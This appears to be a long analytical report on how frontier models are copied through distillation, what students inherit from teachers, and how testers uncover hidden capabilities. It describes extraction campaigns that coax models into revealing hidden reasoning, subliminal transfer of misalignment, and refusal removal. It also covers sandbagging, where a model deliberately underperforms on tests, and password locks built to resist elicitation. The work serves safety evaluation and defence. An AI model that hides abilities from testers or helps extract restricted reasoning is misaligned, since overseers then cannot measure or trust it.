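Outsiders can copy some of a model's ability without stealing anything, by training their own model on its answers. The Frontier Model Forum calls this adversarial distillation when they do it covertly or against the developer's terms. RAND lists distillation as one way to obtain a model's weights, since the result may be a passable imitation of them. According to the Forum, the copy's quality depends partly on how many answers the outsiders can collect and how much computation they have for training.

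Copiers often mainly want the model's written reasoning, which developers usually hide from customers. The Forum says a copier can try to get it by asking the model to show its working on hard problems, to criticize and improve someone else's reasoning, or to grade an answer and explain the grade in full. Human teachers and students ask the same kinds of question, so a single request rarely reveals a copier.

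In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. DeepSeek used Claude partly as a grader for reinforcement learning, much as a company might use its own teacher model.

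The companies reached Claude through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic responded by using software to look for suspicious patterns across accounts, tightening identity checks, and sharing evidence with other developers and cloud providers.

These measures did not end the copying. In June, Anthropic told two US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts and 28.8 million exchanges to copy Claude since April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. By September, Anthropic's figure for Alibaba had grown to more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives these figures and describes campaigns by seven Chinese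 labs. Another lab tested more than 12,000 differently worded requests for Claude to reveal its reasoning, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

Banning accounts doesn't help much when the copier can buy conversations that other people have had with the model. Some resellers save their customers' exchanges and sell them. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this route harder to stop than direct attacks.

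The US government has backed the companies' account. In a joint September advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies advised American developers to detect suspicious use, share intelligence, and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers so that the answers are less useful for training. Honest customers whom a developer wrongly suspects could also get worse answers. Martindale reports that China warned of countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models.

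Anthropic and the agencies are not neutral. Anthropic used its February post to argue for export controls on chips. Fortune (2026) covered the dispute over where legitimate industry practice ends. The agencies also got at least one date wrong in their advisory, writing that DeepSeek was copying Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, when Anthropic didn't release that model until September. Still, several American developers have reported such campaigns, so there is little doubt that they happen. It is less clear how much they matter, because a count of exchanges doesn't show how much ability the copier gained.

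Anthropic's own experiments found that distilling a frontier model can help produce a model with dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking, even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. Filters that block dangerous questions to S would therefore not fully prevent a copier from building a dangerous model. The copy also doesn't come with those filters, and may have few safeguards or none.

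Nobody outside the company can query T, so keeping it in-house does protect it from direct copying. The September report supports this. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not available to the general public, and all the campaigns since February had targeted generally available models.

But outsiders can still get part of T's ability through S. The agencies report that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, and if that was also true of version 5, Moonshot copied part of a restricted model through its public version. Copying S would give outsiders less of T's ability than that, because S has its own weights and they can copy only what S learned.

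Copying adds a separate term to the expected loss for S. Suppose there is a 90% chance each year that someone copies S, and that the copy would do 5 units of harm, a quarter of what the stolen original would do. The expected loss from copying is then 4.5 units a year, far more than the expected loss from theft of either model. Better security for S's weights would not reduce this loss, because the copier does not need access to them. The company would have to use account checks and monitoring, or sell a less capable S. A copy already in circulation also makes the theft of S less harmful, which slightly strengthens the case for spending the security budget on T.

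### What strong security costs and when it is worth it

Developers often object that high security slows research. Google accepts that SL4 may substantially hinder innovation and says the whole field must adopt it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's security levels to research secrets, such as new training methods. It finds that the constraints on daily work become noticeable at level 3 and that levels 4 and 5 would probably reshape how a company operates, with isolated facilities, government-style vetting, and limits on travel and communication.

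Weights are easier to protect than ideas, however. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but researchers carry ideas in their heads and discuss them at conferences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more for ideas than for weights, and suggest that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its research secrets. Most researchers could then work much as before.

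How burdensome it is to secure T also depends on what T does. If T only writes training examples, staff can query it through a narrow interface and never need to read its weights. Limiting how much data can leave the servers, a common precaution, would be awkward. The 1.7 trillion tokens that T might write for S would take up about 7 terabytes as plain text, more than T's own weights, so a thief could hide the weights in the normal traffic. The company could solve this by training S inside the same secure area and letting only the finished S out. A T that works as a research agent across the whole company is harder to confine, and strong security would slow more people down.

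Another objection is that guarding a model achieves little if rivals soon release something similar. Google allows itself to use a lower security level when public models have similar abilities and weaker security, and RAND sees no value in securing copies of a model whose weights are already public. Just Security reports that Chinese models have trailed American frontier models by about seven months on average since 2023, and cites a Brookings Institution suggestion that distillation partly explains the small gap.

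This objection is right that H should include only the harm a theft adds to what would happen anyway, but the correction lowers H more for S than for T. If several public models already match S, the added harm from stealing S might fall from 20 units to 2, and the expected loss to 0.06. Rivals will usually take longer to match T, because it is ahead of the models its own developer sells.

T's advantage shrinks with time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, matching a model like T that cost $350 million to train would cost about $44 million two years later. The company could then reasonably relax T's security if it had checked that models with T's dangerous abilities were available.

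Companies can also misuse the argument, since each could cite the others' weak security to justify its own. Google says its recommended security levels will work only if the whole field applies them. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this problem by requiring its Risk Reports to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when the company adds little to the risks its competitors' models already pose.

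There is also a commercial reason to guard T, because a company that lets a rival steal it loses its lead. In *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, Osmonbekov (2026) asks how well an AI company can defend its lead against Chinese competitors, which matters to prospective shareholders.

### Deleting the teacher

Once T has finished teaching S, the company could delete T's weights, which is the only security measure that would reduce the risk of later theft to zero. Suppose T exists for three months and the risk of theft is spread evenly over the year. Deletion would then cut the chance of theft from 1% to about 0.25% and the expected loss from 1.0 to 0.25, which is less than the 0.6 for S.

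Deletion works only if the company finds every copy, including checkpoints and backups from training and any compressed versions engineers may have made for their own experiments. Deletion also does nothing about a theft that has already happened, and RAND's evidence suggests the company might not learn of one for years.

A thief could also steal the examples that T wrote and train a new student on them, leaving out the safety training that the company gave S. The company should therefore delete the examples too, or guard them according to how capable a model someone could train on them. Deleting them would make it harder to investigate S if it later behaved strangely.

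Deleting T would also lose the company a $350 million model that it could use to teach the next student. If the company later suspected that T had sabotaged the students it taught, it could no longer question T or examine its weights. Deletion therefore makes more sense for a narrow specialist teacher, which is cheap to replace, than for the company's strongest general model. A company that wants to keep such a model but has no immediate use for it could store one encrypted copy offline, where a thief would need both physical access and the key.

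The company would still need to test T even if it planned to delete it, because it has to choose the right security for the three months of teaching. The results would remain useful after T was deleted, because they would show what S might have learned from T.

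## What a student inherits from its teacher

A company that has tested T might hope to skip the full tests of S, reasoning that S learned from T, so it should be no more dangerous and T's results should cover both models. Developers already do something similar when they rely on the results of a reference model.

"No more dangerous" combines two assumptions. The first is that S's dangerous abilities are no greater than T's, for example that S knows no more about pathogens. The second is that S is at least as likely as T to refuse to share what it knows. The first assumption is usually right, though a company can make it false in several ways. The second is much less reliable.

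### How ability passes to the student

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, looked for a formula that predicts how good a student will be. They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens. They measured each model's loss on text it had not seen, where a lower number is better. Their formula is

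L_S = L_T + g · (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

with

g = L_T^(−c₀) · [1 + (L_T / (d₁ · L̃))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁)

L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's. N is the student's parameter count, and D is the number of tokens it learns from. The expression containing N and D shrinks toward zero as they grow, so a large enough student with enough data would match its teacher. L̃ is the loss the same student would reach if trained ordinarily, without a teacher, and comparing it with L_T indicates whether the student or the teacher is the stronger learner. The remaining letters are positive constants fitted to the experiments. The formula predicted the measured losses to within about 1%.

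A better teacher lowers the first term, L_T, but raises g, because it is harder for the student to imitate. Beyond some point, the second effect is larger, and improving the teacher makes the student worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

To illustrate the effect with invented constants, suppose the second part of the formula is 8/L_T³ for a student with a small training budget and 4/L_T³ for one with a larger budget.

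| Teacher's loss | Student's loss, small budget | Student's loss, larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.30 | 3.15 |
| 2.6 | 3.06 | 2.83 |
| 2.2 | 2.95 | 2.58 |
| 1.9 | 3.07 | 2.48 |

The student does best under the second-strongest teacher with the small budget, but can make use of the strongest one with the larger budget. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) earlier proposed that the student's size determines the best teacher size. Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's size affects the student only through the teacher's loss, and Song and Zheng add that the best choice of teacher also depends on how much training the student gets.

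If the company replaced T with a teacher that scored 80, S might therefore end up weaker. One cannot estimate S's score from T's, even roughly, without also knowing how large S is and how the company trained it.

Busbridge and colleagues observed some students that did better than their teachers, even though the formula seems to support the assumption that a student is no better than its teacher. The second part of the formula is always positive, so L_S always exceeds L_T. Some of the teachers were smaller than the students, which may explain much of why some students did better. The formula also describes an average over ordinary web text, which a model can predict well without knowing much about pathogens.

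Test scores are more useful than losses here, but companies seldom publish them for a confirmed teacher and student. DeepSeek did in January 2025, for its reasoning model R1 and R1's students. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, while students with 32 billion and 1.5 billion parameters scored 72.6% and 28.9%. On a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, the three models scored 71.5%, 62.1% and 33.8%. Since guessing would earn 25% on the science test, the smallest student kept about a fifth of R1's advantage over guessing, compared with over a third of R1's mathematics score. Small students may lose factual knowledge faster than reasoning skill, which would be mildly reassuring about T's biology. But the smallest student started from a model specialized in mathematics, which could account for some of the difference.

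No developer appears to have published dangerous-capability test scores for both a confirmed teacher and its student. The closest evidence comes from comparisons of models from one company, which don't establish whether one model taught the other. According to the thezvi blog post *Claude Opus 5*, Opus 5 is comparable to the larger Mythos 5 on many evaluations and sometimes ahead of it, but lags in hacking and biology. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the hacking tests it reported, and said it had not specifically trained Opus 5 for cyber tasks. Models with similar general scores can therefore differ considerably in dangerous ability, and a company that compared teacher and student only on general benchmarks could miss a difference in either direction.

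### How a student can overtake its teacher

Distillation makes the student more like the teacher, but companies seldom end training there. They might next use reinforcement learning, which rewards the student for answers that work, whether or not the teacher would have given them. If the student practices on thousands of hacking problems that a computer can check, nothing in that training limits it to the teacher's level.

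Specialized data can have the same effect. T might be a generalist that scores 45 in biology, and the company might then train S on a large collection of laboratory protocols for a pharmaceutical customer. S could pass 50 in biology while staying well behind T in everything else. The example of Opus 5 suggests that the choice of training data can change dangerous ability separately from general ability, and a company can raise dangerous ability as well as lower it.

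A student trained on several teachers can be better than all of them at a task that combines their specialties, even if it is no better than each teacher at that teacher's own specialty. Suppose a harmful project has a biology step and a hacking step. One teacher succeeds at the biology step 70% of the time and the hacking step 30% of the time, and the other teacher has the reverse strengths. If the steps are independent, each teacher completes the project 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of the time. A student that succeeds at each step 60% of the time completes it 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. A company could therefore test both teachers, find them safe, and still produce an unsafe student.

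A student can overtake its teacher because it is cheaper to run, so a user can afford more attempts. Suppose that the teacher solves a problem 70% of the time and the student solves it 40% of the time. With n independent attempts, the student solves it at least once with probability 1 − 0.6ⁿ, which is 64% for two attempts and 78% for three. Real attempts are less independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. The user also has to recognize the correct answer, which is easy for attack code that either runs or doesn't, but much harder for a laboratory procedure.

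Developers have had to decide whether safety results for one version of a model apply to another. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 with more computation for each answer. According to 4o4-ai, a website that summarized the system card, OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong proxies for Pro's, but tests Pro separately where the extra computation could materially change the risk. The Decoder reported that Google gave Gemini 2.5 Deep Think a new safety review because of its "exceptional differences" from earlier models.

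Cheap models can also catch up quickly with their predecessors. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall benchmark score of GPT-6 Astra, released that September, at about 15% of the cost per task. A user can therefore buy six attempts from Sol for the price of one from Astra. OpenAI has not disclosed whether Sol learned from Astra, and an overall score doesn't show whether the two are equally good at hacking. Still, even if a company's cheap models trail its best one by a safe margin, that margin may disappear within two months.

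### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also pick up preferences and habits that its training examples never mention. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning.

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the design and repeat part of it:

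1. The researchers give a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls.
2. The teacher writes data unrelated to the trait, such as sequences of numbers.
3. The researchers filter out anything malformed or connected to the trait.
4. They train a student, which starts as a copy of the original model, on what remains. A control student gets data from a teacher without the trait.
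5. They ask both students neutral questions, such as what their favorite animal is.

In the best-known example from the original study, the student chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect also extended to misalignment. A student trained on number sequences from a misaligned teacher gave misaligned answers nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the control students.

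A little algebra shows how numbers can carry a love of owls. Let θ₀ be the weights that teacher and student start from, and let v be the small change in weights that gives the teacher its trait. On any input x, the change shifts the teacher's output by about J(x)·v, where the matrix J(x) records how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one training step to reduce its squared difference from the teacher's output, its weights move by

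Δ = η · J(x)ᵀ · J(x) · v

where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between the student's movement and the teacher's change is then

v · Δ = η · |J(x) · v|²

which is never negative. Copying the teacher on any input at all therefore moves the student toward the teacher's weights, or at least not away from them, and the input need have nothing to do with owls. The argument relies on both models having the same J(x), which they do if they start from the same weights. It holds only for small changes and says nothing about how large the effect will be.

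Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different weights, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) concluded in August that transfer requires the same starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since shown in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that transfer can occur without the same starting weights, though sharing them helps a great deal. They used small models from the Pythia and OLMo families and counted the runs in which the student chose the teacher's favorite animal more often than every control student did.

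| Relation between teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The first three rows are for Pythia models. Every row is well above what chance would produce.

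T and S differ in size, so the fourth row is the closest match to their case. The typical rise in that row is small, but the largest was 44.8 points, and a company could not easily predict whether its own student would show a small rise or a large one. Tang and colleagues also tested on-policy distillation, which transferred preferences more consistently than training on the teacher's numbers and required less training. Their models had at most about a billion parameters, so these effects may differ in size in frontier models.

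The strong effect in the first row is the relevant one if the company makes several specialist teachers from one base model and distills them into a fresh copy of that model, or if S starts as an earlier version of T.

Van der Weijden and colleagues replicated the effect but found it uneven. A student based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, trained on number sequences from a teacher instructed to love Donald Trump, named Trump as its favorite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Some animals, however, became less popular with students whose teachers loved them. Chess moves generally transmitted preferences less well than numbers, and a Mistral model showed almost no effect for any trait. If researchers can discover what protects that model, developers might be able to avoid the problem.

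Inspecting or filtering the data is not much help. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the sequences of a teacher with a preference from ordinary ones, and it did barely better than guessing. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that the original study's format filter discarded between 23% and 38% of the number data, but the trait still reached the student. The paper also follows traits through several generations of students. Where the trait reached the first student, it faded slowly and was still present in later ones, so a flaw in T might persist through several later models.

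It is unclear whether a dangerous ability could pass to S in this way, hidden in harmless text. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) mentions experiments in which abilities transferred, but its example is predicting the outputs of a small random network. It also mentions the transfer of backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular input triggers. Knowledge of how to grow a pathogen consists of many specific facts, and nobody seems to have passed anything like it through number sequences. For now, subliminal learning is more a reason to examine T's alignment before it teaches than a reason to expect S to acquire T's knowledge of biology.

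### Ability without the teacher's refusals

A student can also inherit a weakened tendency to refuse harmful requests. This matters for an in-house teacher because the company has less reason to train T to refuse. No customer will use T, and refusals get in the way when T writes biology lessons for S.

Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of a teacher's weakened refusal passes to its student. They compared a model's internal activity on 148 harmful prompts and 165 harmless ones to find the pattern that goes with refusing. The more of this pattern is subtracted while the model runs, the less it refuses. They weakened teachers to various degrees this way, had them answer harmless prompts, and trained fresh copies of the same model on the answers. They then gave teachers and students 100 harmful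 requests and counted how often each complied.

| Amount of weakening | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

They then divided the rise in the student's compliance by the rise in the teacher's. For Qwen2.5 at the strongest setting, this ratio is (60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 0.61, so training on harmless text alone gave the student about three-fifths of the teacher's damage. The Llama-2 student showed little of this damage until its teacher had almost stopped refusing.

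The two models had about 7 billion parameters each, and every student was a copy of its teacher, which is the most favorable condition for subliminal learning. Konig and colleagues also did not try subtracting a random pattern of the same size, so some of the effect might come from disturbing the teacher in any way. They acknowledge both limits. The result is good evidence that harmless data can carry a teacher's weakness, but it is weak evidence of how much S would inherit from a T of a different size.

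Students can lose refusals even when nobody has weakened the teacher. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025), a general-purpose model learned from the answers of a medical model, Meditron-7B. On 50 harmful medical prompts, the teacher gave unsafe answers to 33 and the student-to-be gave them to 23. After distillation the student gave unsafe answers to 43. It ended up worse than its teacher and worse than it had been before, so neither model's result would have been a safe guide to it. (A teacher that fails on 33 prompts out of 50 was not a model of restraint to begin with.)

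Distillation adjusts the student only on the examples it sees. If these are all ordinary questions with helpful answers, T's refusals never appear in the data, because nobody asked T anything it would refuse, and the training loss doesn't measure how the student responds to a request for a nerve agent. The student becomes more knowledgeable and more inclined to answer, and it keeps its old refusals only if training happens not to change them. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that refusals eroded in several families of models trained only on harmless tasks.

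Adding examples of refusals to the training data can make a student less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes this happening in an attempt to teach students to resist jailbreaks in many languages, even though only 3.1% of the attacks succeeded against the teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini. The paper attributes the result to the students copying the wording of the refusals without learning which requests to refuse. The students also got worse at mathematics.

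Distillation does not always make a model more permissive. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that models distilled from a reasoning teacher refused 32% of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.52% for similar models without this distillation. The distilled models also leaked private information about half as often under one kind of attack. But they refused only 8% of questions about events after their training data ended, when it would have been better to admit ignorance. A company could not have predicted these mixed effects from the teacher's results.

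Further training can also repair the damage. *DART* (2026) reports that a student gained its teacher's reasoning ability without the constraints that keep answers safe. The researchers then audited the student's answers and retrained it on the faults they found, which left it more accurate and less toxic than the model they started with. Companies also train their products to refuse before selling them, so the version of S that customers use should behave better than these experimental students. But that training is specific to S, so only tests of S can show whether it worked.

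### How developers use reference models

Google DeepMind relies on reference models more openly than other companies do. Its model cards describe one model only as "based on" another and don't mention distillation. These cases therefore show how developers reason about related models, which may or may not be teacher and student.

| Model | Date | Reference model | Direct dangerous-capability tests |
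|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | None reported |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hacking |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | None reported |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | None | All areas |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | None reported |

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) argues that Flash is unlikely to reach any of the company's critical capability levels because it is less capable than Gemini 3 Pro, which reached none of them.

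By the following May, the smaller model was no longer clearly less capable. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that the model beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on a coding test by 76.2% to 70.3% and on financial analysis by 57.9% to 43.0%, but trailed it on two reasoning tests. The company no longer claimed that Flash was less capable overall, only that it had no "material increases in performance" in the areas the company's safety framework covers. This narrower claim may well be true, but it needs evidence from those areas, and the card reports such evidence only for hacking. Google DeepMind tested hacking because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the alert threshold, an early-warning level below the critical one.

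Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026) makes the same argument for a still smaller model without reporting a new hacking test. Flash-Lite scored 54.2% on a demanding test of software engineering, the same score the company had published for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was well behind Pro on the coding test above, so the inference is safer here than for 3.5 Flash, but the matching score shows that the smallest model in a family is not always far behind.

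The company then tested a small model in full. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that the model reached the alert thresholds for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some of the experts who tested it got accurate, usable information about every step of the two weapons scenarios they tried, though the average results were modest and the model needed expert guidance. It was also better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at recognizing when it was in a test. Google DeepMind concluded that the model was below every critical level, which partly supports the company's earlier predictions. But the result also shows that a small model can get close enough to those levels that the gap needs to be measured.

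Twenty days later, Google DeepMind relied on those tests to release Gemini 3.8 Flash, explaining in the model card, *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), that the new model had no meaningful new capabilities in the relevant areas. This is the weakest use of a reference model in the table. The two models are closely related, which supports the comparison, but the reference model had already triggered two alerts, so a small improvement mattered more than it would have for Gemini 3 Flash.

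Anthropic mostly tests its smaller models directly and sets their safeguards according to the results. In 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard and Sonnet 4 under the lighter ASL-2. If it had applied Opus 4's safeguards to both, Sonnet 4 customers would have faced restrictions that Anthropic's tests did not call for. Anthropic also tested Haiku 4.5, which is smaller than either model, for weapons, autonomy and hacking risks (*Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*). When it found that Sonnet 5 was much weaker than Mythos 5 at hacking, it gave Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.7 and 4.8. For Opus 5, it used Mythos 5 as an upper bound on chemical and biological risk and applied the same ASL-3 protections as for Opus 4.8.

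Smaller models do not always get lighter treatment. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers three models, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI treats all three as High in both hacking and biology, and adapts the safeguards to each model's abilities.

In most of these cases, outsiders could read the reference model's results because the reference was a released product. A company that relied on T would be citing tests of a model that outsiders couldn't use, so its claim that S is safe because T is safe would give them little assurance unless it also published T's results.

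### What T's score implies about S

If the teacher scores below the threshold, the student probably does too. But a teacher scoring above the threshold doesn't show that the student is dangerous, because the student could score on either side of it.

Suppose the company's students have scored an average of 30 points below their teachers, and that the gaps follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points.

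| T's score | Expected score for S | Chance that S reaches 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 15 | About 0.02% |
| 70 | 40 | 16% |
| 90 | 60 | 84% |

With T at 45, testing S in full would almost certainly waste effort. With T at 70, most students would be below the threshold but one in six would not, so the company would need to test S to find out. Even with T at 90, about one student in six would be below the threshold. Automatically applying T's safeguards to S would often restrict a model that does not need them, much as with Sonnet 4.

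The sound inference gets weaker when the student is a close copy. If students typically score only 5 points below their teachers, with a standard deviation of 5 points, then a T that scores 48 has about an 8% chance of producing an S that reaches 50. That may be too high for a danger measured in thousands of deaths. A company relying on a reference model should consider how far below the threshold that model scored, as well as whether it scored below. This makes Gemini 3.8 Flash a harder case than Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI's exemption for students of models below High doesn't depend on this margin.

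The bell curve also assumes that the company makes S in the usual way. If it adds reinforcement learning, a second teacher or a collection of biology data, its past students are no longer a good guide to S, and a low score for T is no longer enough. The company would also have to make the comparison separately for each danger, as under the EU's Code of Practice.

The company can't make a similar inference about refusals. S can answer most dangerous requests even if T refuses all of them, as the medical experiment suggests. The company can also start with a T that refuses nothing and later train S to behave well. It can sometimes use T's results instead of measuring what S is able to do, but it has to test S's safeguards on S.

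## Capabilities in the student that ordinary tests miss

S scores 40 as released. Suppose the company then fine-tunes S for a few days on biology questions with good answers, and its score rises to 55, above the threshold of 50. How much this matters depends on whether S already had the extra ability and on who else could bring it out.

### What makes a capability latent

A latent capability is one that ordinary testing does not show but that elicitation can bring out at modest cost. Let s(0) be a model's ordinary score and s(B) the best score that testers can reach by spending a budget B on elicitation. S has a latent capability at the threshold of 50 if

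s(0) < 50 ≤ s(B)

This holds here, because 40 is below 50 and 55 is above it. The definition is precise only if the budget, B, is specified precisely. B also has to be small compared with the cost of building a model that scores 50, because with unlimited money a company could teach almost any model to reach that score. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who could spend a seven-figure sum on computation but could not train a comparable model from scratch. S cost about $17 million to train at the prices assumed earlier, so a $1 million budget would be about 6% of that.

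*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as having a latent capability if it succeeds when someone words the request a little differently, or if a model with nearly the same weights succeeds. The paper offers both conditions as heuristics, and neither refers to money.

A model can fail a dangerous question for several reasons, which call for different tests.

| State of the ability | What S does in the test | What would change the result |
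|---|---|---|
| Latent | Tries and fails | Better prompts, tools or light fine-tuning |
| Absent | Tries and fails | Substantial teaching |
| Refused | Declines to answer | Removing the refusals |
| Deliberately hidden | Appears to try, but does worse than it could | Usually, training on correct answers |

The formula would also count refused and hidden abilities as latent, since elicitation raises the score for both. Refusal is easy to recognize because the model declines openly, but deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, can look exactly like inability.

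Latent and absent abilities are also hard to tell apart, because S tries and fails in both cases. They differ in how much training S needs to succeed. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) distinguishes recovering an ability a developer has suppressed from acquiring one the model never had. A company that publishes S's weights should worry about both, but only recovery involves an ability S already has.

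### Password-locked models

Testers rarely know everything a model can do, so they can't tell whether their elicitation has missed something. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) solved this problem by building models whose hidden abilities they already knew. They trained a capable model to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without the password.

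Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from one part of a subject usually restored performance on the rest of it. Reinforcement learning often worked too, but it did poorly in mathematics, where the locked model imitated such a weak model that it almost never produced a correct answer to reward.

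The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Demonstrations from Llama 7B, a mediocre model, left the locked models short of their real ability no matter how many the researchers used. The company therefore has an advantage in testing S, because T can write better demonstrations than most outside testers could obtain. The difficulty is that T's demonstrations might teach S something new as well as bring out what it already knows.

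Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the test adversarial. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, some locked and others merely strange, and another team had to identify the locked ones. The second team classified one of the five correctly using transcripts, prompts and measurements of internal activity, and two when it could also train the models.

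Prompting did not reliably recover the hidden abilities. Training on one correct demonstration of the task recovered them fully in every locked model, but it sometimes also raised the scores of models that had not been locked. The method is therefore better at measuring what a model can do than at proving that the model hid it. That is usually enough for a safety policy, because knowing that S can reach 55 matters more to the company than knowing why it scored 40. Taylor and colleagues caution that abilities locked with a password may be easier to recover than those a model chooses to hide.

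Researchers have since developed better ways to recover hidden capabilities and stronger locks to hide them. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance in eleven locked models without retraining them. They adjusted each model's internal activity to match its unlocked state. The method needs a few examples of the model performing honestly, which testers might not have for S. It also failed against one kind of lock, which disrupts the model's internal activity again at every step.

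Jang and colleagues built "locked" models that resisted reinforcement learning. On a coding test, the original model passed about 65% of cases and the locked one about 20%. Extended reinforcement learning barely improved the most firmly locked version, but fine-tuning on good examples restored its performance. A company that tried only reinforcement learning on such a model would wrongly conclude that it lacked the ability.

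Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, went further by training a model to resist prompting and, to some extent, additional training. They looked for correct answers in the model's private reasoning to confirm that it still had the ability and was withholding it. Testers could examine S's reasoning in the same way, though finding no correct answers there would prove little.

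All of these models hide abilities because researchers trained them to, so they are poor evidence of how often an ordinary student hides abilities. They are much better evidence of how well the tests find hidden abilities. If a method can't recover an ability that researchers know is there, a low score from that method should not reassure anyone about S.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

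In 2025, OpenAI applied strong elicitation to a real product, the larger of its two gpt-oss models, before publishing the weights. Wallace and colleagues tried to make this model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as a skilled attacker could. They first used reinforcement learning to reward it for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without harming its general abilities. They then trained one version for biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and another for hacking, with practice challenges and a command line.

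The released model scored zero on one set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human experts' baseline of about 20%. But fine-tuning did not raise the model to expert level at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though OpenAI had created training data for that skill.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss did slightly better than OpenAI's o3 on one of the company's biology tests and worse on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model was also below High in both biology and hacking.

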